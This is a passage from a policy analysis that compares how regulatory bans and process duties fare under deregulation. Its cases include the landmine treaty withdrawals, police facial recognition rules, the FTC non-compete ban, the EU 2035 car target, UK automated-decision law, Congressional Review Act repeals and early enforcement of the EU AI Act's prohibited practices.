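All four surviving bans are in statutes or a treaty, and the three that ended were executive policies or agency guidelines. Legal status, which mattered so much for US chemical rules, therefore explains these cases at least as well as the idea that bans based on moral objection survive while bans based on suspected danger end once evidence arrives. These cases suggested that idea, so they cannot also test it.

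The 2009 episode supports the legal explanation. Bush's limits and the Dickey-Wicker clause rested on the same moral objection, but only Bush's limits, which a president could change alone, disappeared. The Delaney Clause on food additives also supports it, since the clause rests on suspected danger rather than a moral objection and is still law. A moral ban in agency guidelines that survived several hostile presidents would be evidence against the legal explanation, but none of these histories contains one.

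## Bans that were repealed, struck down or weakened

Since 2022 governments and courts have undone or loosened bans on weapons, police technology, employment contracts and automated decisions, and European Union (EU) legislators are now softening a ban on petrol cars. Most of these bans were in statutes or a treaty, the same legal forms that seemed to protect the older bans on embryo research and biological weapons.

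### Landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to make, use, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or touches them. 122 countries signed it in the first two days (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). China, Russia and the United States never joined. Among Russia's western neighbours, Lithuania ratified in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined over the next two years, and Finland and Poland followed from 2012, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026).

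Those five countries reconsidered after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the treaty to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence. The Finnish and Polish parliaments approved withdrawal in June, before the Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, dates the Baltic withdrawals to 27 December 2025, with Finland's due on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

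Human Rights Watch argues that the withdrawals put civilians at risk for no good reason. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Landmine Monitor figures cited by Global Rift. But the departing governments expect to need the weapons. Finland is preparing to restart production at home and build a million landmines (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*).

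In peacetime, a member can leave the treaty by giving six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the fighting stops. Ukraine has the most urgent military reason to leave, but cannot do so while it is at war. It says it has "suspended" the treaty until the war ends, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow.

The withdrawals from the mine ban treaty count against the idea that moral revulsion is enough to protect a ban. Most armies doubt that biological weapons are useful, whereas Russia's neighbours think mines would help them resist an invasion. The withdrawals are weak evidence of whether bans survive better than process duties, however, because a country that leaves the treaty is also freed from its duties to clear mined land and report each year. About 160 countries remain members.

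### Police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photo or video with a database to suggest who the person is. New Orleans banned its police from using it in 2020. From 1 July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's express permission. The state police could still use it, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021).

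Both places reversed course in 2022. Reuters (2022) attributed the trend to a surge in crime and more lobbying by the software's developers. Homicides in New Orleans had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two, and police said they needed every tool available. The city had approved its ban when crime was low, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022).

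Virginia's facial recognition ban lasted exactly a year. Most members of each party in both houses voted to replace it, including every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus, although concern about racial bias had been a main argument for such bans. The vote count comes from the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022); the association represents the industry and supported the change. Virginia is a weaker counterexample than it looks because lawmakers suggested they had always meant the ban to be temporary while they studied the technology, according to ID Tech Wire.

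The replacement, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), is a long list of process duties. Police may use facial recognition for 14 purposes, such as identifying a crime suspect or a missing person. The software must find at least 98% of true matches in federal tests and perform about equally well across race and gender. Each force must publish a policy, keep records of its searches and report on them every year. Officers cannot use a match to justify a warrant, though a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence. An operator who searches for an unauthorised reason commits a crime, and the force must dismiss anyone who does so twice.

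Virginia's 2022 act loosened the rules for local police but tightened them for the state police, whom the ban had not covered. Legislators kept a smaller ban on tracking an identified person through public places in real time. In 2025, when New Orleans was debating whether to allow live facial recognition, the trade news site Biometric Update still counted Virginia among the places that forbid it.

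New Orleans changed its rule with much less care. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use facial recognition software to investigate 39 types of violent crime. Mayor LaToya Cantrell had asked for the change and called it a "tremendous stride towards greater public safety", according to the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022). A judge was supposed to approve each request, but the safeguards the council passed two weeks later left out that step because the judges wanted to know more about the technology first, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The ACLU of Louisiana said that the police and the sponsors had both admitted they had no evidence that the software would reduce violence.

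New Orleans police did not keep to the looser 2022 ordinance either. Project NOLA, a private camera network, ran live searches and alerted officers when it found a match, which EPIC called a clear violation of the ordinance. The council then considered legalising live searches, but the proposal's sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The ACLU reports that emails obtained by a researcher suggest officers were still sending photos to the network that November. The ban had restricted the police, whom a city normally relies on to enforce its bans, so it was weak in practice even before the council changed it.

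### Non-compete clauses

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, issued a ban on almost all contract clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor after they leave. The agency estimated that about 30 million workers, or one in five, had such a clause. The ban would have cancelled most existing clauses and prevented new ones, with an exception for some senior executives.

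The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over the FTC's non-compete ban, and Ada Brown, a federal judge in Texas, set it aside before it took effect. She held that the FTC had no power to issue it and criticised its "one-size-fits-all approach", according to *FTC drops appeal, vacate non-compete ban*, a notice from the car dealers' association NIADA. In a separate case, another court found that Congress had not clearly authorised the rule. The FTC appealed both rulings. After the Trump administration took over the agency, the commissioners voted 3 to 1 in September 2025 to drop the appeals, the FTC announced, and in February 2026 they removed the ban from the federal code.

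The Federal Trade Commission moved to stop defending its ban on worker noncompete clauses despite public support for the ban. The former chair, Lina Khan, had cited more than 25,000 comments in favour, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Moves to Stop Defending Worker Noncompete Rule*. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, the new chairman, Ferguson (2025), agreed that the clauses can be "pernicious" but called the rule obviously illegal. He said the agency would sue individual companies instead, as it had done the day before with a pet cremation business. By blaming his predecessors for overreaching, he could abandon a popular ban without supporting the clauses it prohibited.

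The FTC notice that removed the ban, *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026), also covered two rules closer to process duties, one on how companies sell and cancel subscriptions and one on how car dealers present prices and extras. Courts had struck down all three. They rejected the subscription and car dealer rules because the FTC skipped procedural steps, as the law firm Orrick (2026) explains.

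The difference in grounds matters for bans, though, because an agency can go back and complete a missed step, but only Congress can give it a power it lacks. A sweeping ban raises the question of whether the agency had the power to issue it, just as the 1989 asbestos ban raised the question of whether a milder rule would be enough. State legislatures do not have this problem. Dozens of states continue to enact and enforce strict laws against non-competes, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, and some prohibit them outright.

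### The 2035 car target

In 2023 the EU adopted a law that lowers the limit on new cars' average carbon dioxide emissions to zero from 2035. The average can be zero only if every new car emits none, so the target bans new petrol and diesel cars, as the European Parliamentary Research Service explains. Parliament passed the law narrowly, by 340 votes to 279, according to the European Parliament's *Fit for 55*. The law also provided for a review in 2026 and a later proposal on cars that run only on carbon-neutral fuels, the European Alternative Fuels Observatory notes. The review gave opponents a scheduled opportunity to seek changes.

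In December 2025 the Commission proposed a 90% cut in tailpipe emissions after pressure from countries including Germany and Italy, according to Automotive Logistics' *EU proposes 90% tailpipe emission reduction target*. Manufacturers would have to compensate for the other 10% with credits for low-carbon European steel and renewable fuels, according to a paper from the Council of the EU. A firm whose petrol cars emitted as much as the average new car did in 2021 could still make one in ten of its cars petrol.

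Governments were deadlocked for months. In October 2026 France agreed to support weaker car rules in return for German support for "Buy European" rules on public money (Amelang, *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout*, 2026). In November Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for a cut of 87.5%, which would allow one petrol car in eight on the same assumption. Steel credits could count for up to another 7.5 percentage points (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). Parliament planned a further vote for December (Durán, *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita*, 2026). On 7 December, plans emerged to drop the compensation requirement (Euronews, *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push*, 2026). The 100% target remains law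 until Parliament and the national governments agree on a replacement, but none of these proposals would keep it.

The target is a number, like the 14-day limit on embryo research, so legislators can weaken it a few points at a time. The compensation requirement, which was to replace the last tenth of the ban, is a kind of process duty because it involves buying and accounting for credits. It came under threat within a year, before it became law. The label that replaced the saccharin ban also came under threat.

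The politics also contradict the theory of blame avoidance, which implies that politicians would disguise the loosening of a ban because it is embarrassing. The centre-right EPP, the largest group in Parliament, published the committee result under the heading EPP Group "delivers on pledge to reverse combustion engine ban". The word "ban" helps a rule against apps that undress people in photographs, because hardly anyone will defend such apps in public, but it hurts a rule against something that millions of voters own and may want to buy again.

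Critics, including Green politicians and environmental groups, said the Franco-German deal could leave Europe behind in technologies such as batteries, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Critics warn Franco-German EU car emissions deal would weaken domestic carmakers* (2026). The Commission's original proposal had also divided the car industry, so some firms may have reasons to keep a strict target, but there were too few to protect it nine years before it was due to start.

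### A ban on automated decisions becomes a duty

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone, such as a loan refusal. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Lawyers disagreed about whether this was a ban or only a right that a person could invoke. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that it is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects.

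When Britain left the EU, it kept the GDPR in its own law, including the restriction on letting software make important decisions about people on its own. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that restriction with a general permission, which took effect in February 2026. A company that lets software make such a decision must tell the person about it, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. Parliament kept something close to the old ban only for decisions that use sensitive data.

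Under the old rule, an online lender that wanted its software to reject applicants without human involvement first had to fit the practice into one of the exceptions, for instance by showing that the contract required it. Under the new rule, the lender can normally rely on its own legitimate interest in quick decisions, and its main obligations begin after the software has decided. If an applicant never asks for a review, the lender can comply with the rule without a human ever checking the decision.

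The switch from ban to permission is a smaller change than it sounds, because the old exceptions were wide and two of them already required human review on request. But the British act also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, which determines whether the safeguards apply. A later government could use such regulations to narrow the duty without another act of Parliament.

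When Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act, it ended up with much the same rules as Britain on notice, correction and human reconsideration, although Colorado had started from a heavier process duty and Britain from a ban. Legislators in both places wanted to reduce the burden on business, and they kept the parts that cost a firm little unless somebody complains.

The European Commission proposed a milder change to the same GDPR article in November 2025, in a companion to its AI omnibus. The proposal would replace people's right not to face decisions made by automated means alone with a rule on when companies may make them, and would keep the three exceptions. A company could claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The article would still be a ban with exceptions, but a lender could qualify for one much more easily.

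### Who paid, who decided and what had changed

| Ban | Who bore the cost | Who could reverse it | What had changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Armies of states near Russia | Each member alone, with six months' notice | Russia had invaded Ukraine | Five countries left |
| Facial recognition, Virginia | Local police | State legislature | Crime had risen | Process duties, with a ban on live tracking |
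| Facial recognition, New Orleans | City police | City council | Homicides had risen by 67% | Allowed for 39 violent crimes |
| Non-compete clauses | Employers | Courts, or the FTC itself | A new administration | Struck down, then abandoned |
| Petrol and diesel cars from 2035 | Carmakers and their customers | EU legislators | Fiercer foreign competition | Still law, but likely to weaken |
| Automated decisions, Britain | Lenders, employers and other firms | Parliament | Britain had left the EU | Process duty, with stricter rules for sensitive data |

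Each of these bans took something valuable from an organised group, and several took it from the government's own forces. None covered a practice like social scoring, which few firms would admit to wanting. The selection explanation predicts this pattern.

Who had the power to reverse the rule mattered less. The New Orleans council needed four votes, while the EU needs a majority in Parliament and the agreement of most governments, yet both turned against their bans within three years. A higher legal barrier seems only to delay a reversal. The United States wrote a ban on alcohol into its constitution in 1919 and still repealed it in 1933.

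In four of the six cases, opponents based their argument on a change in circumstances. War and crime made the drawbacks of a ban easier to see, or at least easier to talk about. People gave more weight to what the ban prevented them from doing, though nobody showed that mines had become less dangerous to civilians or that facial recognition no longer made mistakes. The prohibitions on recombinant-DNA experiments, by contrast, ended because evidence showed that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

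Legislators seldom went straight from a ban to no rule. Virginia and Britain replaced their bans with process duties that included a smaller ban, and New Orleans limited police use to certain crimes. A ban can therefore be the strongest opening position for someone drafting a rule, even if it does not last, because legislators who retreat from it end up at a duty. But this is an inference from a few cases, and the car proposals suggest that legislators may retreat beyond the first fallback.

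These cases were chosen because the bans failed or came close to failing, so they cannot show how often bans fail. Only the non-compete ban, the car target and the British data act faced a government that wanted to relieve business of rules, and a court had already struck down the non-compete ban for lack of legal authority. Russia's neighbours and the New Orleans police were not trying to reduce regulation.

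The car target and the British act are the closest remaining tests, and in both, legislators weakened a ban that was costly to industry. The claim that bans survive deregulation better than process duties may therefore hold only for narrow bans on practices with few defenders. A ban on an industry's main product, or on a method that thousands of firms want to use, has no obvious advantage over a duty of similar cost. The Commission proposed to soften the car target less than a month after it proposed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties.

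## Statistics on repealed laws and surveys of public support

Political scientists have studied many more laws than case histories can cover, and there is a full list of the federal rules that the US Congress has struck down under a fast-track procedure. None of the studies described here reports comparing bans with process duties, but they identify other factors that affect whether laws survive, which a fair comparison would have to hold constant.

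### Party, age and repeal in Congress

No government publication lists repealed US laws, so Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, used old newspapers and reference books to compile a list of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. They then estimated how long laws last before Congress repeals them with survival analysis, a method epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with an illness.

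Party politics mattered most. Repeals are most likely when the majority party is ideologically united and has returned to power after a long time in the minority, and each condition strengthens the other's effect. When Republicans regained both houses in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity roughly tripled the predicted chance of repeal (a 208% increase). For a party that had controlled both houses for the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

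Congress was also especially likely to repeal tax laws, and often repealed wartime laws soon after the war. Ragusa and Birkhead do not mention the form of a law as a factor, but two of their examples were bans. The Chinese Exclusion Acts barred Chinese labourers from immigrating, and the Glass-Steagall Act kept ordinary banks out of investment banking. Each lasted more than 60 years. A list drawn from newspapers may miss the repeal of an obscure reporting duty, which would make bans look more fragile than they are.

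The risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a landmark American law passes and then falls steadily, according to *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, a LegBranch post about earlier work on repeal. Comparing an old ban with a young duty therefore favors the ban. The ban on PCBs got through its riskiest years in the 1980s, while Colorado's AI act was two years old when legislators replaced it. If the same pattern holds in Europe, the AI Act's original bans will be most at risk in about 2034.

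Legislatures amend laws more often than they repeal them, and amendments are harder to interpret. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) examines why Congress soon changes some significant laws and leaves others alone. It found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones. This casts some doubt on the idea that support from both parties protects a rule, perhaps because a compromise between opponents includes more provisions that one side wants to change. But Maltzman and Shipan count a law as changed whether Congress strengthened or weakened it. By that measure, the AI Act's list of bans has not been durable, since legislators added to it.

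American politicians have also long fought to dismantle each other's spending programmes, and Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied these fights across policy areas in *After Enactment*. However, spending programmes are a poor guide to whether bans survive, because bans, unlike programmes, can stay in force without funding.

### Environmental laws on European hit lists

Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, come closest to measuring what happens to rules under deregulatory pressure. They studied 19 EU environmental laws that the Commission or national governments had publicly named for cuts between 1992 and 2014 and that legislators had reformed at least once. For all 47 reforms, they compared the new version of the law with the one before.

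The study examined the individual instruments in each law, such as a pollution limit or a reporting duty. For each reform, it recorded whether legislators had removed instruments, covered fewer topics or people, or made the requirements more lenient. Sixteen of the 19 laws were cut in at least one of these ways. Yet cuts were less common than either expansion or no change. For example, legislators removed 26 instruments from the bathing water directive in 2006 and added ten, whereas they removed four from the rules on shipping waste between 1984 and 2006 and added 30.

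Gravey and Jordan did not sort the instruments into bans and duties, but four of their laws allow a small comparison.

| | No cuts found | Some cuts found |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban or restriction** | Hazardous substances in electrical goods | Ozone-depleting chemicals, where an export ban gained exemptions |
| **Process rule** | Environmental management scheme for companies | Environmental impact assessment |

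Four laws are too few to prove much, and firms had no reason to attack the management scheme because it is voluntary. The table does show that the data contain both forms and both outcomes. Rereading the 47 reforms and coding each instrument by form would take much less work than starting again.

The sample leans towards change because Gravey and Jordan left out laws that politicians attacked but legislators never reopened, which would include any ban that everyone was afraid to change. They also gave every change the same weight, so dropping a minor notice counted as much as dropping a limit on a poison. They studied only the texts of the laws, not their enforcement.

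The period they cover may also be a poor guide to the present. Avosetta's *Evolution in EU environmental law*, which covers January 2025 to April 2026, reports that the EU adopted hardly any new environmental laws and tried to soften existing ones. Tsakalogianni (2026), in *“Simplification” as Regulatory Retreat?*, argues that the omnibus packages on chemicals, food safety and the environment are deregulatory despite the “simplification” label. When few laws are expanding, cuts will make up a larger share of changes than they did before 2014.

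### Rules that Congress struck down

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority in each house, with the president's signature. The agency then cannot issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress permits it. Congress normally has 60 legislative days to act. If the session ends first, the next Congress gets a new period, so a new president's party can cancel the previous administration's last rules.

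By 11 December 2025 Congress had used the act to cancel 42 rules, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*: one in 2001, 16 in Donald Trump's first term, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026) lists the 22 by agency but not by form. The table roughly sorts all 22, and 12 of the 16 from the first term, by form, based on their names and published summaries.

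| Closest form | 2017-18 (12 of 16) | 2025 (all 22) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting, disclosure and procedure** | 5: oil and mining firms' payments to governments; injury records; contractors' labour violations; reports for gun checks; land-use planning | 5: archaeological reports before offshore drilling; brokers' reports on digital assets; appliance certification and labels; supervision of payment apps; bank merger reviews |
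| **Ban or closure** | 2: some hunting methods on Alaskan refuges; clauses that stop customers suing together | 3: new coal leases on federal land around Buffalo, Wyoming; California's phase-out of new petrol cars; some vehicle use in Glen Canyon |
| **Limits, standards and charges** | 1: streams near coal mines | 9: three efficiency standards; two air pollution rules; a methane charge; overdraft lending; two sets of California engine rules |
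| **Plans for federal land** | None | 5 |
| **Other** | 4: drug tests for benefit claimants; two on state retirement savings; car-loan guidance | None |

Congress cancelled both bans and process duties, but most of the 22 rules it cancelled in 2025 were neither. Between three and eight were bans, depending on how one classifies the five land plans, which can close areas to drilling or mining.

The Senate votes on the early repeals were close for both bans and duties. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Narrow Margins to Repeal Rules* reports that senators voted 52 to 47 to repeal limits on hunting in Alaska, and by the same count to repeal a duty on oil and mining firms to disclose payments. The vice president broke a 50-50 tie to repeal the ban on clauses that bar joint lawsuits, and senators repealed the contractors' disclosure duty by 49 to 48. Senators do not seem to have found it much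 harder to cancel a ban than a duty.

Supporters described the repeals as savings. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Historic Regulatory Relief* (2017) credited the first 14 with saving at least $3.7 billion and 4.2 million hours of paperwork. Judging repeals by these savings should favour repealing process duties, but the bans were repealed too.

One duty on the list supported a ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump boasts about dumping many Obama-era regulations. Here’s a look at some* (2017) explains that after the school shooting at Sandy Hook, the government required the Social Security Administration to report disability claimants with severe mental illness to the FBI's background-check system. Congress cancelled the reports but kept the law that forbids some people with mental illness to buy guns. A seller can refuse a banned buyer only if the check finds a record, so cancelling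 the reports weakened the ban.

### How timing chose the rules

Most of the rules that Congress cancelled in 2025 were not the ones it disliked most. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) explains that the Biden administration finished its most important rules early in 2024. The Act's fast repeal procedure only reached rules finished from 16 August, so the limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants were safe from it. That left Congress with less important rules, including the one on vehicles in Glen Canyon.

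Most rules survived even within the exposed period. Agencies issued more than 100 major rules without a court deadline, and Congress cancelled two of them. The survivors included a requirement to replace lead water pipes, which is expensive and applies to water systems across the country. Five other cancelled rules came out late because campaigners had sued to force agencies to issue them. Their cancellation also took away the agencies' freedom to write similar rules. Richard Revesz, who wrote the analysis, ran the White House office that managed this timetable, so he has an interest in praising it, but the dates support his account.

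Congress also extended the act to older decisions. Nine of the 22 cancellations concerned land plans and California waivers that agencies had not treated as rules when they issued them, the oldest from April 2022. Older decisions are therefore less protected than they used to be, and a future Democratic Congress could use the same method.

In April 2026 Congress used the method to remove a clear ban. In January 2023 the Interior Department had closed about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota to new mining leases for 20 years, to protect the Boundary Waters wilderness. Congress cancelled the closure after more than three years in force, according to American Action Forum (2025), a policy institute that keeps a running list of such votes. Being a clear ban that was already in force did not save it. The mining industry was an obvious opponent, and an official had made the closure without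 a vote in Congress.

Under this procedure, a resolution can only delete a whole rule, so legislators cannot raise a threshold or delay a date. The adjustable parts that make duties easy to weaken elsewhere therefore don't matter here. These lists are evidence only of whether bans resist outright repeal, and they are weak evidence because each wave includes just two or three clear bans. They also omit the most important number, how many bans and how many duties could have been repealed. If agencies issued 20 duties for every ban in those months, three cancelled bans would be a high rate.

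### Statutes and executive orders on AI

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) is mostly about North Carolina, but one passage compares how long protections for people affected by AI have lasted in American federal policy, the EU and Canada. It concludes that an executive can create rights to challenge a decision quickly but they are easy to revoke, while a legislature takes longer to create rights that last.

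Since December 2020, executive rules have required US federal agencies to list the AI systems they use. In 2024 the Biden administration added duties to tell people about the use of AI, let them opt out, and provide human review and appeal. The Trump administration replaced the 2024 rules in April 2025, keeping the lists, appeals and human oversight but dropping notice and opt-out. All of these were process duties, so that classification cannot explain why some survived and others did not.

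The conclusion that statutory protections last has weaker support. The paper's main statutory example is the AI Act, whose high-risk duties legislators postponed before they took effect. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 without passing, so it provides no evidence about durability. Three jurisdictions are also too few to establish a general rule. However, the difference between statutes and executive policy matches the history of US chemical and pathogen rules.

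### The missing dataset

A proper test would take individual provisions as its unit, because a law such as the AI Act contains both forms. Researchers would choose several legislatures and a starting year, then list every ban and every process duty in force or awaiting its start date when a deregulatory campaign began. For each provision they would record:

- the estimated cost and how many firms bore it
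- whether it was already in force, and how old it was
- whether a legislature or an agency made it
- whether it depended on technical standards or other outside work
- who supported and opposed it

Researchers would then follow each provision for ten years and record repeal, postponement, narrowing and enforcement separately. The people who classify the provisions should not know these outcomes, because knowing that a rule survived may make them more inclined to call it a ban, especially if it combines a ban with a safeguards test.

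The sample would have to be large because costly bans are rare. Suppose governments repeal 60% of costly duties and 30% of costly bans. Researchers would need about 40 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the earlier hypothetical example, only one ban in eleven was costly, so researchers would have to collect about 450 bans to find 40 costly ones. The provisions would also have to come from many separate campaigns to count as independent decisions.

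### Public support, or public notice

A ban could survive because voters want it, or only because they notice when somebody tries to remove it. Repeal records cannot distinguish between these explanations, but surveys could if researchers asked the same kinds of people about a ban and a process duty on the same practice.

Polls that ask about bans and process duties separately can mislead about which one people prefer. Suppose 45% of people most want a ban on emotion recognition in job interviews, 40% want companies to test and disclose it but oppose a ban, and 15% want no rule. Those who want the ban would probably accept testing and disclosure as better than nothing. A poll that asked about each rule separately would then find 85% support for testing and disclosure and 45% for the ban, although the ban is the most common first choice. Polls can also make the ban look more popular than it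 is if they describe it with a vivid harm and the duty with a dull procedure.

A better survey would randomly assign people to read about either the ban or the process duty, with the same description of the harm and the same cost. It would ask whether they had already heard of the rule, whether they would object to its repeal, since that is the decision a deregulating government faces, and how strongly. If voters prefer bans, more people should object to losing the ban even after reading about the rule they were assigned. If bans are only easier to notice, people who have read the descriptions should object to either repeal at about the same rate, but far more should have known about the ban beforehand. With 1,000 people reading each version, a gap of about five percentage points would be statistically significant.

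Without results from a comparison of that kind, the claim that bans are more popular rests on political behaviour, which is mixed evidence. A proposal to reopen the asbestos ban drew an outcry within weeks, while delays to workplace conditions for TCE seem to have drawn nothing similar. That fits both explanations. But dieters fought the saccharin ban, and the largest group in the European Parliament boasts of reversing the ban on petrol cars, so people can notice a ban and still want it gone. Thousands of supportive comments did not save the American ban on non-compete clauses, though people who write to an agency are not a representative sample of the public.

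Visibility therefore seems the safer explanation, because it can account for both the bans that people defended and those they opposed. It would help protect a ban on AI-generated fake nude images, but gives no reason to expect the same protection for a ban on a popular chatbot.

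## What the surviving bans have changed in practice

A sceptic could argue that bans outlast process duties because they change little. A legislature can easily keep a ban forever if few people were doing what it forbids or if nobody has the power to enforce it. The AI Act's original eight bans have applied to firms and police forces since February 2025, so any effect should have begun to show.

### What Article 5 still allows

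The ban on live facial recognition by police has the most elaborate exceptions. Article 5 lets police use it in public places for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack
- to find suspects in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years

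Police also need the national parliament to pass a law that allows such uses. The force must then assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get approval for the search from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, officers can start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours, and stop and delete the data if it is refused. Officers could qualify when looking for a kidnapped child at a railway station, but not when looking for a shoplifter.

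In practice this is a strict licence, and it becomes a complete ban in any country whose parliament passes no such law. But it covers only live searches. Police who run the same software on recorded video fall under the postponed high-risk duties.

Exceptions for medical and safety reasons also narrow the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. The Commission's guidelines, which Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes as non-binding, narrow it further. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, an article in a human resources magazine, the guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data such as facial expressions or voice patterns. A call centre therefore cannot use software to detect anger in its workers' voices, but the guidelines do not stop it from analysing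 the words they type.

The Commission regards this narrowness as deliberate. Its first annual review of the bans, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), explains that they mainly fill gaps left by other EU laws. Some consultation respondents wanted to extend the emotion recognition ban to sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need because it had no evidence that the high-risk duties would fail to protect people there. Those duties had not started, so no such evidence could exist, and their postponement means none can until late 2027.

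Companies and trade associations sent 243 of the 547 responses to that consultation. Most respondents did not ask the Commission to remove any of the bans, but this is weak evidence that the bans cost them little. Most did not ask it to remove any use from the high-risk list either, although the duties on high-risk uses are expensive.

### Fines before inspectors

For large companies, the maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms it is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €140,000.

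Sources disagree about when authorities could first impose these fines. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2025, but according to the Commission's review, the rules on enforcing the bans would apply only from August 2026. The dates differ because the Act's provisions on penalties took effect a year before those on market surveillance, which let authorities investigate firms and order changes. The bans were therefore law for eighteen months before authorities had full powers to enforce them, which makes the lack of any announced cases in early 2026 less surprising.

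Many countries were not ready in August 2026 either. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the authorities that enforce the Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament, reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list showed a national contact point for only eight of the 27 countries. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointments, found in June that nine countries had named both authorities they needed. Twelve, including France and Germany, were partway there. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

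A law firm's count is much more favorable. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* states that every country has notified its authorities to the Commission. The two counts may measure different things, since a government can notify a body before its parliament has given that body any powers. Ireland, for example, named its Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) as one of the Act's authorities, but the WRC's *WRC role under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that its supervision and enforcement powers still depend on further legislation.

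The European Commission's AI Office gained powers over banned practices in August 2026 and now takes complaints from the public about the systems it supervises, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But its AI safety unit has only about 40 staff, and tight budgets have hampered enforcement, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

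### The record so far

By early December 2026 no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5. In its May review, the Commission noted a "lack of practical experience" with the bans. At a meeting in Brussels on 18 November, national governments discussed their work on banned practices, but the European Commission's summary, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), mentions no cases. The ban on sexual images is only days old.

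The closest thing to a case comes from Italy. Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, sells a plug-in that reads employees' messages in Slack and Microsoft Teams to estimate their stress. Workers choose whether to switch it on, and employers can get a weekly report on the whole workforce. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected the company in June 2025 after press reports. By December Myndoor had rebuilt the system to use anonymous identifiers and was issuing reports only when at least ten workers were using the plug-in, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026).

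In May 2026 the Garante closed the investigation without establishing a violation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor but issued warning* (2026). It warned Myndoor that future reports could let employers work out who was stressed, and told it to prevent this. It imposed no fine, and only one company had ever received a report.

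This is a real change to a product, but little of it is due to the ban. The Garante acted under data protection law and cited Article 5 in support. Italian employment law already barred employers from collecting such information. The plug-in also seems to fall outside the ban under the Commission's guidelines because it analyses text, and The Privacy Partnership Podcast describes it as a high-risk system that escaped the ban. The Garante's use of Article 5 still suggests that a ban can influence how regulators apply other laws, even to products it may not cover.

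The Garante (2026) also used older law against an undressing app, temporarily restricting the use of personal data by Clothoff's British Virgin Islands company before any EU ban on such apps applied. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into generative AI under another of its digital laws, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

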